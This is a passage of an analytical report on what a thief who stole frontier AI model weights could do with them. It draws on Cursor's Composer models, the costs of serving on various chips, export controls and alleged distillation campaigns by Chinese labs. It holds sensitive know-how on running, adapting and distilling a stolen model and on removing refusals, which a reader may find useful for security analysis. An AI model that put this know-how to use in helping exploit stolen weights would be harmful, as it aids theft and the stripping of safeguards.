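So Kimi's weights could support a better model than Composer 2, which nearly tied with its base. A team can keep improving the same copy for months, at least in a field where success is easy to check.

### Whose computing made the model

In a post quoted by Digital Applied (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor wrote that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor put its own share at 85%.

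To make Composer 2, Cursor used three times as much computing as went into the base model, Kimi K2.5. For Composer 2.5, the base accounts for 15% of the total computing and Cursor's share is the other 85%, or about 5.7 times the base. If both figures count the same things, Cursor used almost twice as much of its own computing on Composer 2.5 as on Composer 2.

These shares probably understate what the Kimi weights were worth, because they cover only the final model and leave out the trial runs Moonshot used to find a workable design. Such trials took most of the computing for Olmo 3. Moonshot also had to keep a very large training run stable, which Cursor did not, and it used its own method to do so over 15.5 trillion tokens of text. Cassano started from an open model to save time. If his team had first learned to pretrain, then to do the middle stage, then reinforcement learning, customers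 would have waited very long for a useful model.

The figures suggest that having the weights does not remove the need for further spending. Cursor got a trillion-weight model for free, but to compete in a single field it then trained the model further, using several times the computing that the original training took. Cassano said the company had tens of thousands of chips, while the big labs had millions. A thief with a few hundred chips could run a copy of Kimi and make modest changes, but could not repeat what Cursor did.

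A thief who had stolen a leading coding model would start from a better position than Cursor did, because the victim would already have done much of this work. The thief would also have less to gain than Cursor did from doing more of it. Kimi K2.5 left much room for improvement on Cursor's tasks, and Cursor could close much of the gap with partly public methods.

### Why Cursor then trained a model from scratch

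Cursor already wanted its own base model when Composer 2 came out. The team thought Composer 2, though large, was probably smaller than competing models of similar ability, and retraining does not make a model larger. In April 2026 Cursor announced a partnership with Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also owns the maker of the Grok models (now called SpaceXAI). Cursor said it had wanted to push its training much further but was "bottlenecked by compute". In May it said the two companies were training a significantly larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total computing.

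They released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Cursor did not say whether this was the model it had announced in May. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, much of it records of developers working with agents, along with scientific and other professional material. An old copy of Cursor's code was accidentally included in the training data, so the company left CursorBench out of its results.

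Grok 4.5 scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's general index, 16 points more than the previous Grok and fourth overall, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. The leader, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60. Grok 4.7 came out later in the year with a new, larger base model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that it scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8% for Fable 5.1. On long command-line tasks, it was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol and 20 points behind Fable 5.1. It was well ahead of both on a test of legal work.

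Within about a year, Cursor had gone from retraining other people's models to helping to build one that was nearly as good as the leading models. It did this by joining SpaceX, which already knew how to pretrain models and had one of the world's largest collections of chips, not by improving Kimi's weights until they surpassed the leaders. SpaceX had secured the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion, and later completed the purchase. In announcing the deal, Cursor named access to SpaceX's chips as a main benefit. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported that by 30 November Cursor's editor had been renamed Grok Build, though it kept the software around the model, which was what had made the editor popular.

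Cursor's best model at the time was a retrained version of Kimi, whose weights anyone could download for free. The price therefore shows how much SpaceX was willing to pay for Cursor's users, revenue, data and staff.

### Smaller adaptations

Most companies that retrain an open-weight model attempt far less than Cursor did. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 retrained to answer questions on which the original avoided criticizing the Chinese government. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts on some 300 sensitive topics, and the model's scores in mathematics and reasoning hardly changed. The retraining succeeded in changing what the model was willing to say, but it added no new ability.

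Even that change was not always stable. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, examined a smaller model in the same series. It answered freely at full precision, but some of the old refusals came back after they compressed its weights to save memory. The retraining seems to have suppressed the original behavior without removing it. A thief who changes a stolen model and then compresses it to fit on cheaper chips could have a similar problem, and would have to test the version they plan to use.

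In November 2025, the start-up Prime Intellect took the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a mid-sized model from Zhipu AI, and gave it its own post-training. The result, INTELLECT-3, did better on tests of mathematics and programming than the finished model Zhipu had made from the same base. This suggests that, for a model of that size, a small company could replace the developer's post-training with its own without losing performance on those tests. But Zhipu had finished its version months earlier, so some of INTELLECT-3's advantage may come from newer methods.

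### What a thief could expect

None of these companies needed to know how a model had been trained in order to run it. Microsoft could sell access to OpenAI's models while its own AI chief was still asking how o1 worked, and Fireworks ran Kimi, which Moonshot had trained, for Cursor. But OpenAI and Moonshot wanted their customers to succeed, and Moonshot had published a report on its model, which open-source programs could already run. Someone who stole a secret model with an unusual design would have to work out more without help.

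The evidence is strongest on adaptation. In the earlier illustration in months, r was the thief's pace of improving the copy divided by the victim's pace. On CursorBench, Cursor improved faster than the leading labs for a while. Kimi K2.5, released in late January 2026, scored well below Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. About seven weeks after Kimi K2.5, Cursor's Composer 2 scored above Opus 4.6, released in early February. Cursor had therefore covered more than ten weeks of Anthropic's progress in about seven, so r was at least 1.4.

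That estimate is too generous for most thieves. It comes from Cursor's own test, in the one field where the company had a million users to learn from, and some of the improvement was a one-time gain from fitting the model to Cursor's software. It also describes a follower catching up with abilities that others already had. On Terminal-Bench, Cursor's model fell further behind the leader despite a second round of training on the same base. Composer 2 was about five points behind GPT-5.4 when Cursor ran both, and Composer 2.5 was 13 points behind GPT-5.5, although OpenAI reported the GPT-5.5 score itself. For a skilled company, an r near 1 seems plausible for several months in a field where programs can check the answers. These cases give little reason to expect it in other fields.

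Microsoft and Cursor both moved to new base models for their successors rather than extending the borrowed weights. This required chips, data and pretraining skill, which a copied file doesn't provide. Their experience supports the earlier caution that r may fall when a thief has to replace the stolen model. To stay near the frontier after that, a thief would need to already be a serious AI developer or find a partner that is one.

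Yet the borrowed weights did help Cursor learn to train models. Its first Composer model, in late 2025, relied on reinforcement learning. Composer 1.5 used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning, and Composer 2 added continued pretraining. The company took part in training a model from scratch only after that. At each step, a working product brought in money and data while the staff learned the next stage of training. Cursor did more of its own research because it was competing for customers and could not count on somebody else's next model being good enough, whereas East German industry did less when it received more stolen technology. Whether a thief did more or less research would depend on what they wanted the model for and whether they had competitors.

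All the companies in these cases already had strong engineers, and companies rarely publish technical reports about adaptations that failed. The results therefore show what can be done with another lab's weights by a company that already has the skill to build on them. A criminal group with the same weights could run the model and perhaps remove its refusals, as Perplexity's modest project suggests. It couldn't use most of what Cursor learned, because it would lack the environments, the chips and the fifty people.

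## Running someone else's model at scale

Microsoft and Fireworks ran models they had not trained, with help from the models' developers. Engineers who run open-weight models often have less help, and many have published accounts of their work. These accounts indicate roughly how many chips a copied model needs and how long it takes to get good results from it.

### The hardware for one copy

Kimi K2.5, Cursor's base model, has 1.04 trillion weights and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, the file is 1.04 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for this work, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 13 H100s.

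That would leave no memory for the text the model is working on. Chips usually come in servers of eight, so in practice a thief would need two servers, which would leave about 240 gigabytes free. The newer H200 has 141 gigabytes, so one server of eight barely holds the weights. Storing the weights at 4 bits halves the memory needed, at some risk to accuracy.

Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token requires about 2 × 32 billion = 64 billion operations, plus some to relate it to earlier text. An H100 can do nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If arithmetic were the only limit, one chip could generate about 31,000 tokens a second. Real systems reach about a tenth of that, mainly because chips spend so much time moving data.

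To generate one token for one user, the chips have to read 32 gigabytes of active weights from memory. That takes an H100 about a hundredth of a second, long enough to do the arithmetic for about 300 tokens. Engineers therefore process many requests together in a batch, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that benchmarks such systems, larger batches produce more tokens per chip, which lowers the cost, but each user waits longer for the next token.

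Newer models need more chips and more computation. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). By the same calculation, it would need 35 chips to hold its weights and 208 billion operations per token. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models, so a stolen one might need even more.

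### Splitting a model across chips

The simplest way to run a model that is too big for one chip is to cut every layer into slices and give each chip one slice. The chips then have to exchange partial results at every layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers can instead put whole experts on different chips and send each token to the chips that hold its experts. This leaves more memory free for large batches, but some experts receive many more tokens than others, and the other chips have to wait for the busiest chip. DeepSeek solved this by keeping extra copies of popular experts.

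Each request also has two phases, prefill and then decode. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which is mostly arithmetic. During decode, they generate the answer token by token while rereading a stored record of the conversation, the key-value cache. Decode depends mostly on memory. If the same chips do both, new prompts keep interrupting answers in progress, so large operators give each phase its own servers.

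### How long it took to match DeepSeek

DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model in December 2024, and outsiders could run it on Nvidia chips immediately, but it took them longer to run it as cheaply as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek published an overview of its serving system on 1 March 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The Decoder reported that each of DeepSeek's eight-chip servers generated about 14,800 tokens a second.

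On 5 May the team behind SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, published its attempt to match this. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a system of 96 H100s that generated 22,300 tokens a second per server. That is higher than DeepSeek's figure, but the test was easier, with short prompts and a steady load. In conditions closer to those of a performance profile DeepSeek had published, the system generated text 6.6% more slowly than DeepSeek's, although the team had to simulate one of DeepSeek's techniques to make the comparison. It processed prompts 20% more slowly, or about 6% more slowly with the work spread perfectly across the chips.

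So outsiders needed about four months from the release of the weights, and nine weeks from the release of the recipe. The nine weeks are a poor guide to how long a thief without the recipe would need, because the SGLang team followed DeepSeek's published design and used DeepSeek's own code for communication between chips, matrix arithmetic and the placement of experts. The team also thanked dozens of engineers at Nvidia, LinkedIn and other organisations.

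The tests do show how much speed a thief would lose without these methods. When the team simply sliced the layers, the same hardware generated about a fifth as many tokens. That would ruin a company competing on price, but it might hardly matter to a spy agency. At that speed, 16 H100s running DeepSeek-V3 would still generate about 8,500 tokens a second, or more than 700 million a day, if the prompts were short.

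Outsiders got the second model running at scale much sooner. Moonshot released Kimi K2, which closely follows DeepSeek's architecture, on 11 July 2025. Nine days later, LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reported slightly higher speeds per server than for DeepSeek's model, on somewhat better chips. Outsiders also keep finding improvements. On Nvidia's newer GB200, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reported 7,583 generated tokens a second per chip in June, and by September LMSYS had reached 13,386, partly by storing the experts at 4 bits. A thief could use all this work if the stolen model resembled the public ones. If its design were unusual, the thief would be where outsiders were in early 2025, but without the help DeepSeek gave them.

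### From one copy to thousands of agents

The Kimi K2 system ran on 128 H200s, with 32 processing prompts and 96 generating text. Together the 96 generated 288,000 tokens a second. Each handled 480 requests at a time, so each request received about six tokens a second, roughly reading speed.

LMSYS put the cost at $0.21 per million generated tokens, with chips rented at $2.30 an hour. In 2024, RAND had assumed less than $5 per million. But the $0.21 covers only the rent of the 96 chips that generated tokens, and the test prompts were only 2,000 tokens long. Agents' inputs are much longer, reportedly averaging 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, because they include the files the agents have read and the results of earlier steps.

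For agents, memory is therefore the main constraint. In the test, each generating chip held about a million tokens of conversation (480 × 2,000). At 40,000 tokens per agent, a chip could hold about 25 agents. Five thousand agents would need 200 chips to generate text and, if the test's ratio still held, about 67 more to process prompts. At $2.30 per chip-hour, those chips would cost nearly $15,000 a day, or about $3 per agent.

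This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two or three. Agents that read a lot need more chips for prefill, though a good system caches the part of a conversation it has already processed. DeepSeek's service read 56.3% of its input tokens from such a cache. The model's design also matters. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) explains that DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, needs about a fiftieth of the cache memory for million-token conversations.

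### The same weights, different results

An agent also needs software that connects the model to its tools. To run a command or search a file, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, in a format it learned in training. A program reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation. If the program is built for a slightly different format, the agent fails even though the weights are intact.

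Moonshot AI received so many complaints about this that it began testing the companies that host its models. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own service. One score measures how well the host's copy agrees with Moonshot's about when to call a tool, and the other is the share of tool calls that are correctly formed. The results below are for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2, tested that November.

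| Who ran the weights | Agreement on when to call a tool | Correctly formed calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot | About 84% between its own runs | 100% |
| DeepInfra, Fireworks, Infinigence, NovitaAI | At least 80% | 100% |
| vLLM (open-source program) | At least 80% | 76.0% |
| SGLang (open-source program) | At least 80% | 73.1% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

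Even Moonshot's own runs do not agree fully, because the model picks its words partly at random, and Moonshot considers agreement above 80% acceptable. By that standard, most hosts were running the model properly, and their malformed calls came from the software around it. Nebius's low agreement suggests a problem with how it ran the model itself. If errors were independent, an agent that made 72% of its calls correctly would make ten correct calls in a row only 4% of the time, though many agents can retry.

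vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account of one repair, shows how small the causes can be. On the first attempt, Kimi K2 made only 218 valid tool calls on vLLM, compared with nearly 1,300 on Moonshot's service in the same test. vLLM was dropping a setting that marks the start of the model's turn, so the model often continued the user's text. Empty messages in the conversation history became stray code in the prompt. vLLM also rejected calls with slightly irregular labels. Moonshot's service avoided this by standardizing the labels in the history before passing it to the model.

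Moonshot's engineers helped find the causes and changed their own files, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to unavailable tools. Moonshot's service prevents these with a component called the Enforcer, which vLLM did not have.

A competent engineer can fix any of these faults after finding them, but can't tell from the weights where to look. Willison says users of open models are lucky to get even "loose instructions for running them on a single platform". When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in 2026, it published a broader set of tests and wrote that the knowledge to run open weights correctly must be open too. The full set of tests takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* adds that some faults show up only in very long answers.

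That is a small burden for a thief, but the thief would still need something to compare the results with. If the victim sells access to the same model, the thief can ask the public service the same questions. With an unreleased model, the thief would have to judge from the answers alone, and might use a damaged copy for weeks without knowing it.

### Moving to other chips

The programs that serve a model depend on kernels, short routines written for a particular type of chip. A model tuned for Nvidia's chips needs new kernels before it runs well on another company's, which matters to a thief in a country that cannot freely buy from Nvidia.

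Within five months of DeepSeek-R1's release, Huawei was running the model at scale on its Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that links 384 Ascend chips and generates 1,943 tokens a second per chip, not far below the roughly 2,200 per H100 that the SGLang team measured on conversations of similar length. Huawei's engineers wrote their own kernels and converted the weights to an 8-bit format that suits the Ascend. The converted model scored about as well as DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. In August, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) reported 2,400 tokens a second per chip.

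The paper by Zuo and colleagues has 46 authors, 36 from Huawei and ten from SiliconFlow, a company that hosts models. A Chinese lab or ministry could probably get that kind of help with a stolen model, but a criminal group could not.

DeepSeek V4 shows that the process is still uneven. Only Nvidia's chips could run R1 on the day it was released, but Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT could also run V4 on its release day, and DeepSeek has served part of its own V4 traffic on Huawei chips from the start. However, DeepSeek designed V4 partly with Huawei's chips in mind, and an American lab whose model was stolen is unlikely to have done the same.

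AMD's chips are a better indication of what happens without such preparation. On the first day, they produced only one or two tokens a second for each user. By day 26, AMD's engineers had replaced generic routines with tuned ones and made the model more than 100 times faster, according to Shan and colleagues. Nvidia also had trouble with one of its own serving programs, which assumed a network width of 4,096 and would not run because V4's is 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that stopped the program but left the assumption in place, and for over a week the program produced corrupted text without reporting an error.

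A weaker Nvidia chip avoids the rewriting but is slower. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 generated tokens a second per server at Ant Group on the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That is about a third of the H100 figure.

### With the lab's code and without it

All these teams had advantages that a thief would lack: published architectures, working reference code and developers who answered questions. Moonshot now gives hosts early access to find faults before a release, which helps explain why some new models work on the first day. Shan and colleagues estimate that engineers spent thousands of hours tuning V4 and published most of the results. A thief with a secret model has to do this work privately, with people it can trust to keep quiet.

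A thief who reaches the weights may also reach the code that serves them, since a lab has to load both onto the same machines. That code would reveal the architecture, the prompt format and the missing settings, and would probably be worth more to the thief than any public documentation. It would be less useful on different hardware. Google runs Gemini on chips it designed, so a thief with Nvidia or Huawei chips would have to rewrite much of the code, but could still use the original as an exact description of what the model should compute.

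These cases suggest that the delay d in the earlier illustration would be days or weeks for a conventional model on Nvidia chips, and one to several months for efficient serving on other chips. A radically new design without its code could take much longer, but no public case shows how long.

### Hundreds of chips or many thousands

A thief who uses the model for only a few valuable tasks, such as searching an adversary's software for flaws or assisting a weapons laboratory, needs very little hardware. Sixteen H100s rent for under $900 a day, so the thief could afford to run the model inefficiently. Mass deployment takes far more hardware. In early 2025, DeepSeek's service used an average of about 1,800 chips to generate 168 billion tokens a day, and its models were small by current standards.

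New American rules fall between these two scales. Until November 2026, US export controls restricted the shipment of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. The department's export bureau, BIS (2026), released a rule to close this route. The Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

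Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the size of the numbers it handles. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to American companies.

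The law firm Perkins Coie equated 790 million of these units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so the threshold is about 760 chips. By the estimate above, that many chips could run about 14,000 agents on a model the size of Kimi K2.5. A thief who wants a few hundred or a few thousand agents can stay below the threshold, or use chips already in the country. The threshold applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres. Separate copies of a model do not need to be linked, so the rule limits serving less than it limits a large training run.

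Chip supply constrains a service with millions of users, but how much is uncertain. Hundreds of thousands of restricted chips may have reached the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies in the year before May 2026, according to a Reuters source cited by Quartz (2026). The new rule covers later changes in how such chips are used, but enforcing it abroad will be difficult. In January 2026 the United States also began to consider licences for sales of the H200 to China. The think tank IFP (2026) estimated that this could permit sales of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make that year. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* put the limit on sales at about 890,000 and expected that many to allow deployment "at a scale not currently available to Chinese labs".

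Banerjee's doubt that a thief could compete openly with OpenAI therefore seems right for Russia but less certain for a large Chinese company, which already serves its own models and could run a stolen one on the same chips. It would need more chips only if the stolen model needed more arithmetic per token than its own. For example, a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active weights needs more than three times as much arithmetic per token as Kimi K2.5, so the same chips would serve perhaps a third as many users.

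## What can be learned from a model's outputs alone

A company that cannot get a model's weights can still ask the model questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and American companies and officials accuse several Chinese labs of doing it on a large scale without permission. The labs had neither the weights nor the original training methods. A thief with the weights can ask the same questions and learn more from each answer, so the labs' gains suggest a rough minimum for what a lab of similar skill could learn from a stolen copy.

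### Copied text and copied probabilities

Before writing each token, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 entries, and then picks one. Users of a commercial service normally see only the picks. Distillation in its original sense, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, uses the probabilities. Call the stronger model the teacher and the one in training the student. If the teacher gives token v the probability p(v) and the student gives it q(v), training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

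−Σ p(v) log q(v),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Training on text alone reduces −log q(x), where x is the single token that the teacher happened to pick.

The probabilities contain much more information than the text alone. Suppose the teacher, partway through a diagnosis, gives "flu" a probability of 60%, "cold" 30% and everything else 10%. A student trained on the probabilities gets all three numbers at once. Someone who has only the text would have to repeat the question more than 300 times to estimate the 30% to within five points, and that estimate would cover only one word of one answer.

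Lambert, of the Allen Institute, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that commercial services do not give users the information needed for the original method of distillation. The term now mostly means training on text that a stronger model wrote. Many services also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful to train on. Google's Gemini used to show this reasoning, and Lambert thinks Google hid it because it feared distillation.

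A thief with the weights would face none of these restrictions and would have no account to suspend. The thief could record the probabilities at every position, read the reasoning in full and leave out any filters that run outside the model. Only computing power would limit the number of questions, and it is cheap at this scale. LMSYS's 128-chip system for Kimi K2 generated 288,000 tokens a second. At that rate, it could produce 400 billion tokens, the top of Lambert's estimate of what two Chinese labs obtained from Anthropic's Claude, in about 16 days for less than $115,000 in chip rental. Longer answers or a larger model would cost more, but probably not more than a serious lab could afford.

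### Copying compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 compared distillation with reinforcement learning. The team put one copy of a base model with 32 billion weights through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and trained another copy only on text from R1. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 47% of the problems and the distilled model solved 72.6%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 55% and the distilled model 62.1%.

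Alibaba's Qwen team ran a test closer to a thief's situation, because the team had the teacher's weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a student with 8 billion weights that solved 55% of AIME problems after training on a stronger model's answers. Reinforcement learning raised that to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours. When the team instead had the student write its own answers and trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, it reached 74.4% in 1,800 chip-hours, about a tenth of the computing. A lab that sees only another company's text could not have used this method, because it would not have those probabilities.

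In both experiments, the students were small, the teachers were much stronger, and the answers were easy to check. A student also needs to be large enough to reproduce what its teacher can do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists scores for several models distilled from R1, which itself solved 79.8% of AIME problems. The student with 32 billion weights came close to that score, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9%.

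A leading Chinese lab's largest model, however, is already nearly as good as the teacher, and reinforcement learning probably matters more at that point. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers cannot replace them. Lambert notes that generating these attempts takes most of the computing. Copied answers help mainly before this stage, because a model that never solves a task gets no reward to learn from, and some good examples can get it started.

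A lab can do without even these examples. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, though the process was less efficient and the model's reasoning was harder to read. Copying seems to be a cheap way to approach the teacher's level, and reinforcement learning a way to exceed it. Further progress depends on varied training tasks, checking programs that the model cannot exploit and software that keeps long runs stable. A lab has to build most of that itself, so losing access to American models would probably slow a strong Chinese lab without stopping it.

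### What Anthropic reported

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The token counts below assume 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is Lambert's guess.

| Lab | Exchanges | Tokens, roughly | What the lab was after, according to Anthropic |
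| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the labs' questions with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses and other data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

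In a later letter, dated 10 June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators linked to Alibaba, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). That is more than the other three labs' exchanges combined.

The labs collected answers to imitate, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade responses, as a reward model does. Anthropic says that labs also use such access to generate tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A capable model can evidently produce substitutes for some of the reward models and training tasks that a thief would not get with the weights, though these are probably worse than the originals.

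Anthropic concluded that the labs' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The company has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with these labs and supports export controls on chips. The number of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much better the resulting models became.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Lambert called the likely effect very mixed. He thought DeepSeek's exchanges were probably the work of a small team and would make a negligible difference to its next model. He thought Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained enough to improve their post-training meaningfully. For comparison, the example answers used to train Olmo 3 came to 20 billion tokens. But he did not consider distillation crucial to the labs' post-training.

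He may be too dismissive of DeepSeek's share. Epoch AI points out that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, which is close to the top of the table's range for DeepSeek. But DeepSeek split its questions among several purposes and already had a good reasoning model, so it had less to gain than those small models did.

Using the answers also takes skill. Lambert says researchers have often seen a student model get worse after training on a particular teacher's text, for reasons they did not expect. He considers finding out what helps to be a research problem. A lab that already runs many training experiments can solve it much more easily than a newcomer.

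### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The advisory's main conclusion, quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, is that these campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

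SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the agencies' accusations against each company. Moonshot allegedly trained Kimi K2 using GPT-4o and Kimi K3 using Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.AI allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but SecureWorld notes that they present this as an inference and give no direct evidence that the government directed the campaigns.

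Release dates weaken part of the case against DeepSeek. The advisory links its V3 and R1 models to a list of American models that includes Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before any of those three came out. Outputs from those three can only have gone into later versions, so they cannot explain the results that made DeepSeek famous. The list also includes older GPT-4 models, which might have contributed to those results.

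The advisory also calls DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had said the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The commerce ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

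The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. He also quotes Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. Lambert objects less to the distillation than to the false identities and the tricks for extracting hidden reasoning.

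The White House adviser Michael Kratsios had already made the accusation about Fable 5 against Moonshot in July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, quotes a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, that Moonshot must have trained a leading model in 15 days, since Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. This is a good answer to the claim that K3 is mainly a copy of Fable. It does not rule out that Moonshot used Fable late in post-training, or used other Claude models earlier. Post-training for the larger Olmo 3 model took only about nine days in total.

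No outsider has been able to compare these companies' models with what they would have built without distillation, so it is unclear whether distillation is the core of their strategy. They still seem to do a lot of research. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which would be strange if copying supplied most of what they needed.

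Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, gives a narrower explanation in Interconnected. He says independent labs use distillation because China has no equivalent of the American companies that pay experts to write and check training data. He expects that losing access to distillation would set these labs back only temporarily, because a data industry is not hard to build. He argues that labs inside large technology companies need distillation less because they can use their parent companies' data. The accusation against Alibaba is some evidence against this last point, although a lab may distill heavily without depending on it.

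### When copying helps a follower catch up

Copying lets a follower catch up only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does. Epoch AI considers this question for labs with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Copying published or leaked techniques helps a lagging lab less than one might expect. The leading labs also read their rivals' papers and hire their rivals' staff. A lagging lab that learned every technique on the day a model was released would still need perhaps three months to train its own model with them, and the leader would keep improving in that time.

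Distillation helps followers more than the leader, which has no stronger outside model to learn from. Epoch AI estimates, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the computing a lab needs several-fold. The models distilled from R1 needed far less pretraining than ordinary models with the same scores. The reduction was several-fold in science but more than a hundredfold in mathematics, so a single test can be misleading. On broader abilities, Epoch AI cites OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which may be several times smaller than GPT-5. People comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, though the smaller model does noticeably worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap without closing it.

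The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further in September, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Lambert had already given a counterexample. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time better than its larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of this to distillation from versions of Opus inside the company. A distilled model can surpass the model it learned from if its developers add something of their own. Xu suggests that the United States might keep its lead longer by allowing some distillation, because labs that rely on it have less reason to learn the harder parts of building models, as seems to have happened in East German industry.

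### Whether the copies are fragile

On 23 April 2026, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo on distillation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, he wrote that companies that build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the integrity and reliability of their models. He expected the foundations to weaken as American companies got better at detecting distillation.

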